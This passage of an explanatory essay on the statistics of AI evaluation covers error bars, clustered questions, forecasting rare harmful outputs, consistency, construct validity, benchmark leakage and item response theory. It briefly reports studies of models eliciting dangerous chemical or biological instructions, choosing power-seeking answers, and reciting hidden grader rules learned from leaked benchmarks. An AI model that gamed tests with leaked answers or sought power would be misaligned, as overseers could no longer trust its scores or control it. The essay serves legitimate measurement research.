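All these intervals assume that the tester draws cases independently from the test distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from a much larger "super-population" of questions, so that a score can be evidence of an underlying skill. But Miller calls this population hypothetical and unseen, so nobody can check whether the questions represent it fairly. The French examiner's forty questions have the same problem, because the examiner chose the topics. Forty good replies would support a failure rate below 7.3% only if the examiner had drawn the questions at random from ordinary French.

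Some of the confusion comes from using one score to measure two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. As ExecutiveGov explains, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions, and the second is performance across a broader population of similar ones. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 95 of a benchmark's 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 95%. The interval from 88.7% to 98.4% applies to its generalized accuracy.

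A test must also have the same mix of cases as users' requests to give a reliable estimate of how often the system will fail in use. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of short requests and 20% of long ones. If 1% of the test requests are long, its expected failure rate on the test is about 0.7%. If 30% of users' requests are long, its expected failure rate in use is about 6.4%.

The system also has to stay the same. Developers update models, and results for one version don't automatically apply to the next. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to detect unannounced declines.

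Finally, the test items must be new to the system. Suppose a model memorised the answers to 60 of 100 published questions during training, and gets 35 of the other 40 right. It scores 95%, but its success rate on the new questions is 35/40 = 87.5%, below the lower end of the exact interval. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot access.

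### Questions that come in groups

Independence often fails because benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one problem in several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong. In the extreme case, the model gets either all or none of the questions in a group right. A tester with 300 successes on 30 groups of ten then has only 30 independent results, which support a failure rate below 9.5% instead of 1%.

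Miller recommends adjusting the *standard error*, a measure of how far a score typically falls from the true rate because of which questions were chosen. The adjustment adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group, and the term is large when a model tends to get both right or both wrong. Miller calculated the adjusted standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, dividing that number by the square of the ratio of the adjusted to the unadjusted standard error gives roughly how many independent questions would provide the same precision.

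| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Adjusted error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. They show how reliably the model answers that question, but 299 correct answers to one question are not 299 draws from the test distribution.

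Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. A small mathematics model answered them all. Each set had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty, but the number of templates varied:

| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation of the score | How often an ordinary 95% interval was right |
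|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval was wrong about half the time, although it looked as precise as before. A standard formula from survey sampling predicts how much grouping multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

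Here m is the number of problems per group, and ρ measures how similar results are within a group, from 0 (no more alike than any other results) to 1 (identical). For these templates ρ was about 0.74, so ten versions of each should multiply the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66 and the standard deviation by about 2.8. The measured factor was about 3.5. Qiu got very close to 3.5 by also accounting for the limited number of templates.

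Groups matter less when their members differ more from one another. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and ρ was about 0.04 for a typical system. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn from the whole benchmark.

Adjusting the error estimate afterwards can't fully make up for having few groups in a test. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole groups from the test results, the 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. A test with just one project can't show how much projects differ, so Qiu estimated ρ from earlier results and used it to widen the intervals. For a model's average score on single attempts, the widened intervals contained the true value at least 93% of the time.

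This quantifies Ryle's advice about the soldier. More shots in still air are like more versions of one template, while a shot in a crosswind starts a new group.

### Failures too rare to test for

A failure rate of 0.1% may be good enough for a French speaker but not for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail on at most one 10-hour mission in a billion. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. They calculated how long testers would have to wait to see even one failure:

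| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A run without failures is no quicker. At 95% confidence, it would take about three billion missions, or 3.4 million years of running time.

Because programmers usually fix each bug they find, testers can save time by plotting how the failure rate falls and extending the trend. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second, because that bug would hardly ever cause a failure.

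Another way is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure the one-in-a-million rate and calculate the lower rate from it.

The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, which is a claim about very rare events. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, perhaps because the programmers misread the same sentence in the specification. A century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions are independent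 even though the system is hundreds of times less reliable than they think. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program received a million inputs each, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive far fewer inputs in use than a tester can run. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try ten every second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. Language models that answer billions of requests are in the opposite position. Even after 2,995 successes, the failure rate could still be just under 0.1%, which would mean almost a million failures in a billion requests.

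### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A test that records only success and failure doesn't measure how close the system came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may give a harmful answer on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that the query produces the behaviour in question. Even if no query in a test produces the behaviour, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

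The forecast works as follows:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 queries and measure each one's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities of the words from the model.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, plot the logarithm of the proportion of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
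4. Extend the line to a smaller proportion, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. Fitting the line to just these two points gives the last two rows of this table:

| Proportion of queries | Elicitation probability at least | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
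| 1 in 100 | 0.1% (measured) | −3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% (measured) | −2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | −1.33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) | −0.89 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, here 2/3. The tester would therefore expect the most dangerous of 100,000 queries to work about once in eight tries, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

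Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for queries meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance so they could compare forecasts from small samples with results from larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

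Many of those probabilities were tiny, because the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a more realistic test, they sampled answers from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key piece of information anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would elicit that information more than half the time. The researchers also forecast which system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. In that test, the predicted highest probability differed from the true one by 0.05 on average.

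The method goes beyond the bound for a run without failures because it adds an assumption about the tail, the rare queries with the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* type, for which the line in step 3 is approximately straight. They support this assumption with an analogy to how regularly language models improve with more training, and with the accuracy of their forecasts.

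The forecasts covered samples at most about a thousand times larger than the test, so they don't show whether the line stays straight at a billion queries. If a model misbehaves only at a certain phrase, as a combination lock opens only at a certain combination, and one query in a million contains that phrase, the line won't stay straight. The ten highest scores among 1,000 queries would almost certainly come from queries without the phrase, so the line through them wouldn't reflect the misbehavior. A developer's trend of repaired bugs can mislead for the same reason.

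Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test. They point out that attackers may change their queries in response to what the model does. Ordinary users are more predictable, so the assumption is safer for accidental failures than for deliberate misuse.

### Average success and consistency

A system that is right on 96% of single tasks can still be unreliable at the many jobs that consist of several tasks that must all go right. If the tasks are independent, it completes ten without an error with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, and a hundred with probability below 2%. To complete ten without an error 95% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.5% of single tasks.

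An average of 96% can also describe quite different dispositions. Suppose system A has a 4% chance of failing every time it meets any question, while system B always fails on the same 4% of questions and never on the rest. If a tester asks each question four times, their results are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 96% | 96% |
| Questions right at least once in four tries | nearly 100% | 96% |
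| Questions right on all four tries | 85% | 96% |

B lacks some tracks altogether, whereas A has every track but does not manifest any of them reliably. Asking three times and taking the most common answer would remove most of A's errors but none of B's. A user who knows which questions B gets wrong can avoid them, but this wouldn't work for A because it can fail on any question.

Researchers at Princeton University found that agents could solve substantially more tasks at least once than they solved every time. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents generally handled technical faults well, but some were sensitive to rewording of their instructions.

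In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested repetition and rewording together on tasks most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same five scored 100% when success in any of four tries was enough, so most of their failures look more like A's than B's. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models.

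Neither figure is a failure rate for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam deliberately over-represents difficult questions. It also has only 136 families, and anyone calculating an interval should treat the variants within each family as related.

A tester can certify consistency directly by testing whole jobs rather than single tasks. If a system completes 299 randomly drawn ten-task jobs without an error, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such jobs. This takes 2,990 tasks, but the tester no longer has to assume that tasks within a job succeed or fail independently.

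## From a benchmark score to an ability of an AI system

If a system completes 299 randomly drawn jobs without an error, the tester has good evidence about jobs of that kind. People who buy or regulate AI systems usually want to know something broader, such as whether a system can answer customers' letters in French. To measure that ability with a score, the tester has to make several choices, and any of them can weaken the link between the score and the ability.

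### Choices behind a score

Suppose a company tests a language model's French with a grammar quiz:

| Choice | In this test | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalisation | A grammar quiz stands in for answering letters | The model knows the grammar but writes useless letters |
| Queries | 500 questions from a textbook | The model saw the answers during training |
| Background conditions | One question at a time, with no dictionary | Staff will use the model with long instructions and a dictionary |
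| Success rule | The reply must be a single letter, A to D | The marking program rejects "The answer is B" |
| Aggregate | The percentage of correct replies | The average hides the fact that every error is about the subjunctive |

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain these choices with an imaginary man who might be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester could show him vases and compare his verdicts with the known answers, or could ask him to list the features that give a forgery away. These are two operationalisations of one ability. If the tester uses only vases from the Yuan dynasty, the results are evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough.

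A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Harding and Sharadin list several signs of this: the test looks like a good match for the ability, its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and they differ from those of tests of other abilities. The test should also resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, which is called *ecological validity*. The grammar quiz has little ecological validity, and a test made from last year's letters would have more. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language model benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they stand for lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research.

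A query is also different from the text a model receives. When the ability is adding two-digit numbers, the query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and "What is 23 + 34?" is one of many ways to ask it. The wording is a background condition, as are any tools, content filters, and the amount of randomness in choosing each word. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model and everything around it as background, though they say this is largely a convention. A company that buys a chatbot also gets the filters and standing instructions, so a result for the network alone may not apply to the chatbot.

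A success rule can cause changes in score that have little to do with ability. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update, because the success rule did not allow for a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a criterion, such as the quality of a translation, with the metric that stands for it, such as the number of corrections an editor makes. Someone who confuses the two can no longer ask whether the metric is a good one.

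A benchmark fixes in advance the queries, the success rules and the method for combining scores, so that different researchers can compare results. This also makes the benchmark easy to reuse for purposes it doesn't fit. Some abilities may never have a good benchmark, such as writing beautiful poetry or organising one particular person's calendar.

### When success is evidence of ability

Even with a suitable set of queries, a model can succeed without using the ability in question. Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on machine learning hold roughly this view:

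A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably does X across the queries for X.

"Reliably" excludes a program that picks every word at random and occasionally gets a sum right. But suppose a tester writes the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model correctly answers 57 without adding. The tester could include the answer in the prompt for every other sum too. The model would then succeed reliably across all the queries, so this view would count it as able to add.

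Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, modelled on the idea that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried:

A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which, reliably across the queries for X, the model succeeds at X if being directed at X is the best explanation of its output.

For convenience they say that a model "tries" to do X when being directed at X best explains its output, without claiming that it has a will or intentions. To find out whether a model is trying in this sense, they propose a behavioural test with two parts:

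- The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that is relevant to X.
- The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to X.

For addition, changing 23 to 24 is relevant, and replacing "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is irrelevant. The expected results are:

| Original prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After rewording the sum | Is the model trying to add? |
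|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 becomes 58 | Still 57 | Yes |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | Still 57 | Still 57 | No |
| The same, but asking for a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably a different number | Probably a different number | No |

The tester can also check whether the model is only repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, replacing "output 57" with "output 12" should make it answer 12.

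A model can try to add and still fail. If its totals are always one too low, it answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34. Its output changes with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes both parts of the test while getting every sum wrong. For the relevant changes, the tester has to choose ones that alter the right answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 leaves the right answer at 57, so a model that adds perfectly would seem not to be trying.

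Language models sometimes succeed in ways that resemble the "output 57" case. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) asked models whether stories contained a logical error. GPT-4o leaned strongly towards calling stories consistent, and Gemini-3-Pro leaned towards calling them inconsistent. A model that called every story consistent would score 100% on a test that used only stories without errors, even though it would score 0% on stories with errors.

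Harding and Sharadin give an older example, in which the model BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three simple rules of thumb largely explained its score, including one that accepts a conclusion if it shares enough words with the premise. That rule wrongly accepts "The lawyer thanked the judge" as following from "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that the rules would give wrong answers.

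Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. It cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all background conditions. For some abilities, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, which would leave no irrelevant changes for the second part of the test to use. It may also be unclear how much rewording turns a memorised question into a new one.

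Harding and Sharadin's most important admission is that behaviour never settles which explanation of an output is best. Changing 23 to 24 and then to 25 only gives the tester two more sums, which fit quus (a function that differs from plus only on untested sums) as well as they fit plus. They suggest that settling this may require looking inside the model.

### Failures that disappear from the record

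Harding and Sharadin turn their analysis into a procedure. The tester first chooses a test for whether the model is trying, then gives the model many queries under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that fails the test. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

This keeps failures that have nothing to do with the ability from counting against a model, but it can also hide failures that do. Suppose a model answers sums as Van does, giving 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. The tester asks it all 8,100 sums of two whole numbers from 10 to 99, and checks each answer by raising the first number by 1 and by rewording the question.

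If both numbers are below 57, the answer changes when it should, so the model counts as trying. The model gets all 47 × 47 = 2,209 of these sums right. On the other 5,891 sums, the answer is 5 before and after every change, so the tester concludes that the model was not trying to add and discards them. The model therefore scores 100% on the sums it is counted as trying, although it got 73% of all the sums wrong.

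Harding and Sharadin say that the evidence gets weaker as the tester discards more outputs, and they advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. Both points would raise doubts here. But if the model answered 5 only when one of the numbers was 90 or more, the tester would keep 80 × 80 = 6,400 sums, or 79% of them. That isn't a narrow range, and the model would still have a perfect record on the sums the tester kept.

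Guessing is a more realistic problem. A model that cannot multiply long numbers may give one wrong answer to a question and a different wrong answer when the question is reworded. It then fails the second part of the test, and the procedure discards the questions that were too hard for it. This treats the model like a candidate who fainted during the exam, when it is more like one who skipped the difficult questions. Testers should therefore report the score on all queries alongside the score on attempts, and whether the discarded queries have anything in common, such as large numbers.

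Models that never try are also a problem for the analysis. Developers often train models on people's preferences so that the models refuse to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to try. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, they would want to say that the ability was gone, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The case of the woman in a coma raises the same problem. One repair they mention is to require that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to the result if the model tried it.

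### Altered questions and leaked answers

The most direct way to separate an ability from memorised answers is to change the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with 89 programming tasks, using modified versions made by other researchers. The modifications slightly changed the requirements, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, or changed the model's starting code.

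| Model | Original tasks solved | Modified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |

Familiarity with the original tasks plausibly explains the drop, but the modified tasks may also be somewhat harder. To separate these explanations, a tester would need results from a system, or from people, that had seen neither version. Each model kept about four fifths of its original score, so most of its success cannot depend on having seen the exact task.

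*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for knowledge that a model could hardly have got from its instructions. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify the pitch range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges that the hidden marking program checks. A trained musician might guess the usual ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. But the model also stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, whereas its predecessor did so on only 1.

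An earlier audit, which the paper set out to replicate, provides stronger evidence. When the auditors edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the rule. Harding and Sharadin's test is designed to detect this kind of failure, in which the output stays the same even though the task has changed in a relevant way.

Test questions can also enter a model's first stage of training. The researchers gave four *base models*, which have been through only that stage, a few solved examples and a question, and let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in a programming test called HumanEval, and in one case copied a spelling mistake, "examble". The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every question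 it had reproduced as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | With reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when the questions a model has reproduced no longer count towards its score. The new scores are not estimates of ability, because a model that has memorised an answer might also be able to work it out. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. But it had reproduced 80.1% of the questions, so only 19.9% could still count, and it got about 86% of those right (17.2/19.9). On OpenBookQA, a science test, it got about 97% of the remaining questions right, compared with 98.6% overall.

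The remaining questions may also have been in the training data, even though the model didn't recite them. The reproduced questions are poor evidence for or against the ability. ERNIE solved every HumanEval problem, but it had reproduced all except six of them. Even if those six were new to it and drawn at random, solving them would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 39%.

Testers can reduce the effect of memorisation by writing new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess missing parts of test questions. A model that had memorised a question could fill in details that can't be inferred from the rest of it. All three models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on those from existing benchmarks.

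How much memorisation matters depends on which ability is claimed. Harding and Sharadin point out that Kevin could work for an auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has memorised. In that job he can detect forgeries, although he has no general ability to do so. Similarly, a model that has memorised answers to a few hundred questions can serve a company's customers as long as they ask only those questions.

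### Stating a concept and using it

A model can't answer new questions from memory, but its answers can still give a false impression of what it understands. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can be enough for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a good question will reveal the mistake.

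Formally, they define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that labels each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and exactly one interpretation is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that, of all the interpretations people actually have, only the correct one gets every question right. A person who answers a whole keystone correctly therefore understands the concept, just as three points fix a curve if its degree is at most 2. The same questions are a valid test for a model if models have the same possible interpretations as people. Otherwise, a model might label every poem in the keystone correctly but reject any haiku that mentions winter.

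Mancoridis and colleagues call it *potemkin understanding* when a model gets a keystone right but has the wrong interpretation. To look for it, they took the definition of a concept as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and included slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

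| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that 1 would mean guessing between yes and no. Models that classified several examples correctly, as well as giving the definition, did only modestly better on further examples. The researchers also showed each model its own examples in a new conversation and asked whether they fitted the concept. About 11% of the replies contradicted what the example was meant to be.

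The experiment shows that, for these models, a correct definition was weak evidence of being able to use a concept. The claim that the models' misunderstandings are unlike any person's has less support, because the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They argue from examples that people who understood a concept wouldn't make such mistakes. But plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and fail to notice it in a story, so a correct definition may not show that a person understands a concept either.

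Newer models still have related weaknesses. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions of technical terms that the researchers had subtly falsified. All the models missed the problem in 69 of them. The two models that reason at length before answering both accepted another 78 that at least one simpler model rejected. One false definition said that a standby part takes over when a failure occurs, without saying that the failure must be in the main part. The researchers suggest that the reasoning models knew the subject well enough to fill in the missing words. If so, knowing what a term means made it harder for them to check its definition, though knowing and checking might seem to be tracks of one ability.

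*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found a similar gap between having information and using it. Frontier models did better than open ones at a task that required them to use a structure implicit in their prompt, but did not fully solve it. When the researchers described the structure explicitly, two of the frontier models did well but still made some mistakes.

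### Ability as a hidden quantity

All these experiments compare percentages, and a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. *Item response theory*, which comes from the testing of people, tries to separate the two. It treats ability as a hidden quantity that the tester infers from successes and failures on questions of different difficulty. In a common version, the probability of success is

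P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a says how sharply the question separates abler systems from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a = 1, two systems would have these chances:

| Difficulty of the question | System with ability 2 | System with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% |
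| 4 | 12% | 27% |

The weaker system's expected score is about 62% on a test with questions of difficulty 1 and 2, while the stronger system's is about 38% on a test with questions of difficulty 3 and 4. These scores rank the systems in the wrong order, but a tester who knows how difficult the questions are can still work out which system is more able. The curve's steepness depends on a. With a = 3, a system has about a 95% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and about a 5% chance if its ability is one unit below.

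Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every score, even a plain average, presupposes some theory of what ability is. Taking an average assumes that all questions are equally informative and that errors are random noise. Under item response theory, two systems with the same average can differ in ability. Suppose a test has four questions of difficulty 0, two with discrimination a = 0.5 and two with a = 2. One system gets only the a = 2 questions right, and another gets only the a = 0.5 questions right. Both score 50%, but the abilities that best fit their answers are about 0.86 and −0.86.

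A third kind of theory breaks ability into separate skills. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills may still make a mistake, and someone with only one may guess correctly. Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the same answers from seven open models. Two skill-based theories gave markedly different estimates of social reasoning because, under one of them, some wrong answers could be attributed to a lack of knowledge about the world. Jo and Wilson recommend that testers state what a higher score is supposed to mean and check whether their conclusions hold under a different theory.

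Whichever theory a tester chooses, the usual assumption that errors are independent noise fits language models poorly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long test, but errors with a common cause do not. Jo and Wilson suggest adding terms to the theory for the effects of wording, settings and context. But to separate these effects from ability, a tester has to assume that they average to zero over the ways people would naturally phrase each question.

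Leaked questions distort the estimates in another way. If every system has memorised the answer to a question, it no longer separates strong systems from weak ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this happens mostly to easy questions, which are more likely to appear in training data, so much of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from a few hard questions that have not leaked.

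### Predicting success on new tasks

Item response theory normally estimates a question's difficulty from the results of many systems, so adding new systems can change every system's score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes levels of difficulty on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

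The ratings revealed problems with construct validity. One benchmark, based on civil service examinations, is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also have considerable demands as measured on several other scales. Some tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish among systems that are all above that range or all below it.

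For each scale, Zhou and colleagues defined a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If someone repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but the estimate of 4.3 would not change. Abilities above 5 are less certain, because the rated difficulty levels stop at 5. The fitting method also assumes that every model would fail at a difficulty of 20, and gives this assumption half the weight.

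The researchers then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. The table gives the average chance that the predictions give a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. This chance would be 50% for a predictor that used only the model's average score.

| Questions to predict | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
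|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 81% |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 75% |

This is better than chance even for unfamiliar benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points for the unfamiliar benchmarks. But a separate program made the predictions for each model, and it could combine the ratings in any way that fitted that model's past results. The accuracy of the predictions therefore supports the difficulty ratings more directly than it supports the 18 ability numbers. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and such predictions may be more or less accurate for current models.

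More of a quantity isn't always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, study *propensities*, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk or answering when unsure. One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless takes the third option. The probability of success is therefore highest in the middle of a band and falls on both sides:

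P = A × 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1/(1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and A is chosen so that P reaches 1 in the middle.

Adding ratings for propensities to the ability ratings improved predictions for 10 of 12 models on benchmarks left out of training. The chance of ranking a pair correctly rose by 1.9 percentage points on average. On familiar benchmarks it rose by only 0.15 points, which could easily be luck. The gains are small, but they suggest that some failures come from a model's tendencies. For example, a model that declines to answer whenever it is slightly unsure loses marks on questions it could have got right.

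### One number for many tracks

If a single number determines a system's chances and a is positive for every question, the more able of two systems has the better chance on every question. This strong assumption would fit the vases Ming and Meissen, but not the student and the cook, who can each do things in French that the other cannot.

Current AI systems are often more like the student and the cook. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compared models on 21 visual abilities, including counting and reading text in pictures. GPT-6-Astra came first outright in 11 of them, Qwen-3.8-Max in 5 and Seed-Evolving in 2. GPT-6-Astra was better overall but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at recognising colours. Models with similar overall scores could also have quite different strengths, so a buyer who needs a system to check paint colours could choose the wrong one from the total alone.

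A profile of 18 or 21 numbers is more informative, but each entry still covers many tracks. "Knowledge of the natural sciences" includes both chemistry and birds, and a model may know much more about one than the other. To detect this, a tester can check whether success on some questions predicts success on others of the same difficulty. If the model does well on chemistry questions but not on equally difficult questions about birds, the scale needs splitting.

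Splitting a scale helps only with differences the tester knows how to look for. Any sensible rating would give 56 + 56 and 57 + 56 almost the same difficulty, but a model that answers as Van does gets the first right and the second wrong. If the tester's questions all used numbers below 57, the model's estimated ability would be high, and the curve would predict success on the sums the model gets wrong.

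## What a failed test shows about what a system cannot do

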